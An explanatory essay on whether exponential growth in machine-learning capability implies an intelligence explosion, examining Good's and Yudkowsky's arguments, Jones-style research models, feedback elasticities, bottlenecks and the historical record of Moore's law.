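# Does exponential growth in machine-learning capability imply that AI will recursively improve its own hardware and research?

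## The claim that AI will speed up its own development

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most prominent products are large language models, which Harvard's Belfer Center defines as deep learning models trained on large collections of text to generate and interpret text. These systems have improved very fast, on some measures exponentially. Engineers at AI companies now give them much of the programming and some of the experiments that go into the next model, and chip designers use machine learning to help lay out circuits.

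Many people also conclude from these facts that if AI capability grows exponentially, and if a capable AI can do AI research and chip design, then AI will improve its own hardware and methods at a growing pace. When computer power was doubling about every year and a half, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked about this trend, "what happens when computers are doing the research?" In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he called that line horrifyingly naive. He still held that the future contains a feedback loop, a process whose output today becomes an input tomorrow, that the past did not, so he did not expect past trends simply to continue.

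### From Good's machine to Clark's forecast

The argument dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

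Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but the improvement halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. The machines would keep improving forever without reaching 2.4 times the ability of the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show more generally that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits self-improvement.

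Yudkowsky reportedly popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and may have coined it, while extending Good's argument. In 2008 he used it in a narrow sense, for an AI that improves the system doing the improving. For example, programmers might ask an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human history, in which farming and science supported more inventors but did not change their brains.

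People, automated tests, data centres and AI agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) now work together to produce the next language model, and no program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as recursive improvement if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and warns that AI doing more of the work does not by itself show that this is happening. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term most broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where they do none, and even gains that quickly fizzle out.

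In *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They write that no one has built such a system and that it is not inevitable. For now, they think it more likely that AI will do most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results.

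In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated the odds of the strict version of the claim, in which a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) trains its successor autonomously. He gave this about a 60% chance of being possible by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. His main reason is that AI research consists largely of engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it, and enlarge it again. A fairly uncreative AI could improve itself this way, though more slowly than an inventive one. Clark did not go higher for 2027 because he thought AI had yet to show transformative originality. If research has not been automated by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current technology has some fundamental deficiency.

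The essay and the Anthropic paper share an author and an employer, so they are roughly one opinion. Their forecast is also about who does the work, not how fast it goes. A model could train its successor unaided and take as long as the human team did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Clark's view that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but that is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

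### How developers build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of training text, or a new way to reward good answers. Researchers first try these on small models, which takes computing power beyond what the final model will need. Engineers write the code, prepare the data and keep the chips working together. The training run adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous body of text well. More training follows, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from many examples of tasks and correct responses. Evaluators then test the result, and their findings shape the next round of ideas. All of this runs on chips that other teams design and other companies manufacture.

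AI already takes part in most of these stages, though very unevenly. Programming is the most automated, and Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes most of the code added to the company's codebase. Experiments are nearly as automated. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and Clark reports that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. For the training run, engineers use language models to write kernels, the code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a particular chip. Faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware.

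Fine-tuning a finished model has proved harder. On PostTrainBench, where AI agents try to improve small open models, the top systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that professional researchers had tuned. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

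Most of these uses improve the product. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes them from improvements to the research process itself. An agent that reduces the compute needed for training has produced a better product, but the process that found the reduction is no more efficient than before. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since a training run that uses less compute also frees chips for more experiments, but it still separates a one-off saving from a change that makes the next saving easier to find.

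Hardware improvements take longer to put into use than software improvements. Researchers can try a better training method in their next experiment, but to use a better chip design they must wait for a factory to make the chips, which then need electricity and a building. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the factors that might determine the pace of AI progress, regardless of what the models can do.

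### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its size. This can be written dA/dt = kA, where A is the quantity and k is a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), which has a constant doubling time. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, it compounds and the total grows exponentially.

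Reinvestment can produce exponential growth, but so can other causes. AI capability could double at regular intervals simply because companies keep multiplying the computing power and staff they devote to it, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Acceleration in the relevant sense would also require the doubling time to get shorter. Under steady exponential growth, each year's absolute gain is larger than the last, but the percentage growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

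Exponential growth also tends to end. Adding a ceiling K to the equation gives dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), whose solution is the logistic curve, or S-curve. It climbs more and more steeply until it is halfway to the ceiling, then gradually flattens. While A is small compared with K, the factor (1 − A/K) is so close to 1 that it barely affects growth. The table compares two curves that both start at 1 and at first double every year.

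| Years elapsed | Pure exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

After six years the S-curve has grown sixtyfold and is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that noisy measurements would easily hide. Four years later it is 50% below.

This bears on Anthropic's reason for thinking a stall unlikely, that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without bending. That record is evidence against a nearby ceiling, but very weak evidence against one a few doublings away. However, Ord notes that a process that must eventually level off may still grow by many orders of magnitude first, so knowing that a limit exists does not tell us where it is.

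### Four claims that share one name

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate when they discuss recursive self-improvement. The weakest is a feedback loop. Most technologies arguably have one, because better tools help people make better tools, but its effect may be very small. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster machine code. It becomes perhaps 50% faster the first time it is run on itself, but doesn't improve after that.

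Research is fully automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. Clark's 60% forecast is roughly about whether research will be automatable in this sense.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that capability growth keeps getting faster even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. It does not require full automation, since it might occur in a laboratory where a fixed staff still chose every research question. Full automation does not guarantee it either, since progress in a laboratory with no people might slow year after year as good ideas became scarce.

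In the strict mathematical sense, an intelligence explosion means that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. People who use such models typically expect them to break down before capability becomes infinite, but hope they describe much of the growth leading up to that point. Good used the phrase more loosely, to mean a runaway rise that leaves human intelligence far behind.

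### The four steps of the inference

Evidence that AI wrote most of a company's code shows that AI is contributing to its own development. Concluding from this that research will keep speeding up takes four more steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold.

The claim requires capability to grow exponentially in a unit that matters. According to Clark, the best score on SWE-Bench, a test that asks models to fix real faults in software, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A percentage cannot keep doubling, since it stops at 100, and the flattening near the top comes from the test and may not reflect the underlying skill. The length of task that a model can finish has no such ceiling, so it is a better candidate. But any exponential becomes a straight line if one plots its logarithm, so "AI grows exponentially" is not a definite claim until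 someone names the unit and shows how much a doubling of it helps a researcher.

For AI to speed up its own development, the growth in capability must include the abilities that research needs. Kernels can be tested for correctness and timed, and Clark concedes that such easily verified rewards make kernel writing unusually suited to AI. Much of research lacks such rewards. Cunningham and colleagues consider two ways in which narrow progress could disappoint. AI might get better at AI research and little else, so that it keeps improving itself while the wider economy barely changes. Or it might get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, in which case its self-improvement would stall. Favaro and Clark reply that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. They may be right, but a reader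 can check the explanation of a joke in seconds, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research problem was a good choice.

Those abilities must then speed up research as a whole. The obstacle is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met a mild case, in which Claude produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Experimental compute could also become a bottleneck, because an AI with many good ideas still needs chips to test them on.

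Finally, the speed-up must outpace the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Good skipped this step when he wrote "unquestionably". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats it as the central problem, framed as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or intelligence used to produce more intelligence. His earlier essay had argued from evolution that those returns need not diminish, since natural selection, with roughly constant pressure and no insight, reached human intelligence without visibly slowing down. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, answered the general idea by comparing minds to cities. Cities succeed by getting a great many interdependent details right, and no grand theory of cities lets a planner leap ahead of everyone else.

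Both comparisons predate today's language models, and neither gives a rate. The record of other industries gives more reason to doubt an explosion, since steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI differs in that it might supply the extra effort itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the added difficulty of further progress. By that account, the threshold isn't a particular level of intelligence, so testing how intelligent the models are cannot show whether they have crossed it.

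## When a feedback loop keeps accelerating by itself

Better AI makes research more productive, but every discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next one harder to find. Economists modelled this growing difficulty long before language models existed. Cunningham and colleagues add AI to one of these economic models to find the point at which AI's boost to research outweighs the difficulty.

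### Jones's model of research

Early theories of growth through innovation predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Its core is an equation for the pace of discovery, dA/dt:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is research effort and c is a constant. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute.

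The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries mostly help further research, and negative if they mostly use up the easy finds.

If research effort L stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises whenever φ is below 1, even if φ is positive. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives this rate as c × L^λ × A^(φ−1). With φ at 0.5, for example, quadrupling A doubles the absolute pace of discovery but halves the percentage growth rate. When φ is below 1, growth stays exponential only if research effort also grows exponentially, in which case A grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as the effort.

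*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts φ at about −2 for the American economy if λ is 1, because productivity growth has been flat or falling while the number of researchers has risen considerably. For computer chips, where steady progress took more and more researchers, the paper's figures imply a φ of about 0.8, which is also below 1.

*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points to a rival to Jones's model that fits the same facts. In this theory, the number of products grows with the population, and entrepreneurs replace a product with a new one once the old one becomes too hard to improve. Such an economy could keep growing without ever more researchers, even though no single product could keep improving without them. AI research looks more like a single product, so Jones's model is a reasonable starting point unless researchers can keep switching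 to new approaches.

### Adding AI to the research staff

In Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model, AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and AI capability and human research together produce better algorithms. Training compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A gain in efficiency affects the pace of discovery directly, by adding to accumulated knowledge, and indirectly, by making AI more capable.

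Elasticities measure how strong these connections are. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, so φ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to existing knowledge. Let u be the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and v the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability. If efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by u%. Each of those percentage points speeds up discovery by v%, so the route through AI contributes u times v. The direct route contributes φ, and the total elasticity is

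E = φ + uv

Suppose φ is 0.4, u is 0.5 and v is 0.8. Then E is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. If the next models were more useful to researchers and v rose to 1.4, E would be 1.1. Because the elasticities along the loop multiply, the loop contributes nothing if any of them is zero. For example, if models improved only at writing fiction, v would be zero and the extra capability would not speed up research.

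With human effort and compute fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E−1). If E is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the one before. For E between 0 and 1, the absolute gain still increases each year. If E is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

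With fixed inputs, A grows exponentially at a steady rate only if E is exactly 1; at any other value, growth either fades or accelerates. Some processes naturally have an E of 1. Jones gives the example of dividing cells, which multiply in proportion to their number. He argues that ideas don't inherently accumulate this way. So when a technology has grown exponentially for decades, growing inputs are a more plausible explanation than an E of exactly 1.

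### Three technologies that start out alike

Imagine three technologies that are all tripling every year when their outside inputs suddenly stop growing. Their values of E are 0.5, 1 and 1.2. Setting A to 1 at that moment, and writing g for the starting growth rate (the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10), each follows the equation dA/dt = gA^E. For any E other than 1 the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (E−1)gt)^(−1/(E−1))

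and for E = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, 3^t.

| Years since inputs stopped growing | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 81 | 38,000 |

The three curves start with the same slope. After six months their values are 1.62, 1.73 and 1.79, too close to tell apart with most measures of AI progress. After three years the fastest technology has advanced 31 times as far as the slowest.

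With E at 0.5, the first doubling takes about nine months, the second thirteen and the third eighteen. With E at 1.2, the first takes about seven months and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the previous one. Because the doubling times shrink this way, infinitely many doublings fit into about 4.6 years, at which point the formula gives infinity. Any constant E above 1 eventually gives the same result, so in this simple model self-sustaining acceleration is equivalent to an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

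If λ is 1 and research effort grows 1.73-fold a year, the technology with E at 0.5 will keep tripling every year. After three years it has grown 27-fold, the same as the technology with E at 1 and constant research effort. Someone who saw only the two curves could not tell them apart, although the first technology would start to slow as soon as research effort stopped growing. An exponential record is therefore compatible with a weak feedback loop, and nobody can infer the loop's strength from it without also measuring how fast the inputs grew.

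Measuring the inputs can also reveal a technology that would accelerate if AI did the research. Suppose that AI takes over all the research on the technology with E at 0.5, and that doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort L is then proportional to A, which adds λ, here 1, to the exponent and raises E to 1.5. The technology's growth rate, which used to fall without new hires, now rises without them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes the conventional test for this. Under that test, if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research inputs devoted to them, the loop will run away once algorithms supply the research effort.

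### Burtsev's reproduction number

The threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, takes a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, a small gain in AI's research ability grows over successive generations of models if each gain produces more than its own size in further gains. The reproduction number is

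R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing prevented its use. Burtsev's operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach the next model. Closure can be high without autonomy, since people can review and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and it is low for an autonomous system whose output keeps failing evaluation. The frontier hardening, σ, is the rate at which further improvement becomes less productive as capability advances.

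If R is above 1, small gains grow from cycle to cycle, and if it is below 1, they die away. This is the elasticity condition in another form. If we measure capability by the logarithm of A, χa becomes uv and σ becomes 1 − φ, so R exceeds 1 exactly when E does. In the numerical example above, uv was 0.4 and 1 − φ was 0.6, so R was 0.67. Raising v to 1.4 increases R to 1.17.

Burtsev's version adds the delay between an improvement and its return as better research. The delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. Suppose R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months. Even if research is so fast that only the cycle time limits growth, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year. With a two-year cycle, the limit is about 10% a year.

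*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A hardware loop could therefore have a higher R than a software loop and still be much slower. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a larger gain in one generation of models does not necessarily bring the next generation sooner, and that checking new systems may take more resources over time.

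Burtsev concludes that fast capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A company that doubles its researchers and chips will progress faster, but in his basic model this speeds up the feedback and the hardening equally, so R doesn't change. Conversely, a system whose R has just risen above 1 amplifies its gains so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. The slope of a benchmark curve is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

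Burtsev's simulations also show that a loop can speed up progress a great deal without crossing the threshold. He sets two arbitrary capability levels, which he calls artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Without any AI feedback, the model reaches them after 24 and 96 years. A weak loop whose R never reaches 1 shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. In a stronger case, R starts at 0.75, briefly rises to about 1.06, and drops below 1 again around 30% of the way to the model's frontier. This brief period above 1 helps shorten the times to 13 and 25 years. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so these times are not forecasts.

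In these simulations, R falls because the approach in use can be improved only so far. A new architecture could raise that limit and start another episode of acceleration. Laboratories can also push each other over the threshold of R = 1. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces further gains of 0.7 times its size at the same laboratory and 0.4 times its size at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.7, but the pair has an R of 1.1.

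### How bottlenecks weaken the loop

So far E has been a constant, but the parts of research that AI does not speed up can lower it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that needs two processes whose compute adds together. Suppose each uses one unit and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. A hundredfold cut raises it 1.98-fold, and the gain stays below 2-fold however large the cut.

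The elasticity falls as the AI-assisted process improves. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain it adds only 0.09%. Since elasticities multiply around the loop, the feedback through AI weakens in proportion. This may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

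Economists call such bottlenecks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of essential tasks, so total output can be no larger than the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes infinitely productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, however fast the computer inverts it.

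A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration can still permit a very large speed-up. The limit depends on how well one input can substitute for another, which economists describe with a parameter ρ. It is 1 if the inputs are interchangeable and negative if each is indispensable. When ρ is negative and two inputs are equally weighted, an unlimited supply of one raises output by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2 in the training example, where ρ is −1, and 32 if ρ is −0.2. Similarly, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with compute fixed, unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take about twelve days.

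The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a range of tasks and lets human researchers concentrate on those AI cannot yet do. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If the tasks could not substitute for each other at all, research would go at most ten times as fast, as under Amdahl's law. With the moderate substitutability Tadepalli adopts, the maximum is about 370 times. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough, research can accelerate indefinitely without AI ever taking over the last task.

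Tadepalli shows that automating more tasks would not be enough by itself. Spreading a fixed stock of chips over more tasks leaves less compute for each, so AI must also produce more research per unit of compute. If AI only became more efficient at the tasks it could already do, the tasks left to humans would limit the overall pace. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, because extra progress of one kind cannot make up for too little of the other.

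Jones and Tonetti are more cautious about the whole economy. In their simulations, growth does not explode until the last weak links are gone, around 2060, even if every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. However, they base those speeds on past automation, and the dispute is about how fast AI takes over tasks.

### Loops through narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model an AI that keeps improving itself while the wider economy barely changes. They do this by splitting capability into a narrow kind, which helps to find better algorithms, and a broad kind, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so u and v in the formula for E refer to it, and the formula leaves out broad capability.

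Broad capability will accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep improving it. Suppose E is 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity linking efficiency to broad capability by 0.3%. The growth rate of broad capability then depends on 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so its growth slows even as algorithmic efficiency accelerates. This might happen if AI could surpass people at optimising code by training on ever more computing power, but needed scarce data to become as good at other practical work.

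The split is cleaner in the model than in reality. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration would probably cover a wider group of tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It might also spill over into other tasks, because a system built to optimise benchmarks could discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

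Broadly capable AI can also speed up its own improvement by earning money. A more useful model brings in more revenue, which the developer spends on chips and data to build a better model. The supply of compute then depends partly on what the models earn. This economic loop adds to the research loop, so acceleration can begin even if neither is strong enough alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and found that growth became infinite within six years. AI that was good only at improving AI would get much less help from the economic loop, since its developer would have less to sell.

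### What the models leave out

In Jones's equation, doubling research effort always speeds up discovery by the same factor, however large the effort already is. Trammell considers this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes with any number of today's engineers using today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same problem. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they do not shorten a training run in which each calculation depends on the last. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

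How much this matters depends on how quickly people or AIs get better at dividing up research. If that ability grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the conventional result stands. If it grows more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology, Trammell finds that an explosion still comes, but more slowly. If it improves just enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of education. But that may be a one-time gain.

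Jones's equation also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers equal a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own task model avoids this assumption, but it counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or training, either of which could become a bottleneck.

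The models also usually assume that an algorithmic improvement is equally valuable at any scale, but many of the improvements found so far help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless without more training compute, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing. They also suggest that this dependence on compute may not be inevitable. Developers who expect to have more chips every year have little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed number, but an AI with no prospect of more chips might look for them.

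The least certain connection in the loop is v, the effect of greater capability on the pace of discovery. Two of the economists behind the model make this point in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They list several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

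## Moore's law, an exponential that took ever more researchers

Computer chips are the longest test of these models. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, which is a feedback loop, and chips improved exponentially the whole time. If a feedback loop and exponential improvement were enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, it should have happened in chips.

### What Moore observed and what Kurzweil built on it

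In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, looked at how many components manufacturers could put on a chip at the lowest cost per component. The number was doubling roughly every year. As *anticipating the singularity* (2008) recounts, he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so he was starting from about 64 components per chip. He later changed the doubling time to about two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law.

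Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. For decades chips also got faster, because signals have less distance to travel in a smaller circuit. But according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), the speed of individual processors fell off its exponential trend in 2004, while transistor density stayed on track.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought Moore's law was one episode in a longer trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Five technologies had carried the trend in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.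 Kurzweil expected each technology to follow an S-curve and a new one to take over when the old one levelled off. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would probably come next.

Kurzweil attributed the trend to feedback, such as design software that helps engineers develop the next generation of computers. In his model, computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. This gives dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To explain why the doubling time had also shortened, he added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, so the growth rate of knowledge rises with N.

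The first equation builds in the conclusion by setting the total elasticity E to exactly 1. It has no term for researchers or for ideas becoming harder to find. The second produces acceleration only because spending, N, keeps growing. If N stopped growing, the model would return to a steady exponential. Kurzweil argued that better computers attract more spending, which would make N part of the feedback loop, but his equations don't include that connection.

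### What design software contributed

By 2013 the largest chips in one Intel product line had more than two billion transistors, far too many to design by hand. Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a specialised language, and software translates the description into transistors and checks the logic before a factory makes the chip. Simulation also helps engineers find the critical paths, the slowest signal routes, which limit how fast the chip can run. More accurate simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin.

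It is harder to say how much this sped up Moore's law. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined Intel's engineers limited to computers from 1998, or given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that they could use but not study. He guessed that either change would only shift the doubling time for chips from 18 months to perhaps 17 or 19. Computing power did not seem to him to be what limited the engineers.

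A former Intel engineer replied in the comments that this estimate was too low. The engineer thought chip design time would shrink almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years in the future might make it hundreds of times shorter. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes many physical experiments, much of which faster computers would not speed up. Intel would therefore probably have used the extra computing power to try more radical designs, not to fit more transistors on a chip.

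This is an informal estimate by one engineer who had never designed a manufacturing process. But it fits the engineer's observation that design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Better computers let engineers handle the added complexity in the same amount of time. The industry may well have needed this feedback to keep pace with Moore's law, but it didn't raise the growth rate.

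### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. They used patent records to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men, so a "researcher" here means enough research spending to hire one, whether the firm spent it on salaries or equipment.

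They defined research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers. They assumed density grew at a constant 35% a year, the continuous rate that doubles it every two years. Since the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity must then have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If Moore's law was slowing by 2014, productivity fell even further.

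The size of the increase depends on which research one counts. Stricter definitions give an 8-fold or 11-fold rise, and a broader one gives 26-fold. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the rise. But even an 8-fold rise is far from the constant research effort that a self-sustaining exponential would require.

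The elasticity of about 0.8 for chips comes from these figures. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so each 1% rise in density made research about 0.2% less productive, and 1 − 0.2 is 0.8. Bloom and colleagues adjusted only for research spending, so this estimate already includes the help that engineers got from better computers. Even with that feedback loop through design software, the elasticity was below 1.

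The difference between an elasticity of 0.8 and an elasticity of 1 has a large effect over four decades. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, Jones's equation implies that density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, and each new doubling would by then have taken about eight years. Density actually rose about three-million-fold, and most of those doublings depended on growing research effort.

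According to Bloom and colleagues, chip makers also often treated the next doubling as a target. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. If so, Moore's law held steady partly because of these budget changes, and some doublings could have been much harder than others.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps to build the next one, and the next one needs less work to achieve a gain of similar size. Moore's law fails this test because each doubling of chip density took more work than the one before. Sunehag adds that progress can still get faster in calendar time if the supply of work grows quickly enough. In the chip industry, that supply came from people, and faster chips did not make their brains faster.

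### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

In 1996, Yudkowsky asked on Extropians, a futurist mailing list, what would happen if the researchers did speed up. His answer, which Hanson (1996) quoted in a reply, was that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

The argument starts from the observation that computing power doubles every two years. Yudkowsky took this to mean two years of the researchers' own time. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast, and they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

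2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This assumes that the AIs move to faster chips only after each doubling is complete. If they benefited from every small improvement as it came, the total would be 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. Yudkowsky later restated the series with a first doubling of 18 months, which gives a total of three years.

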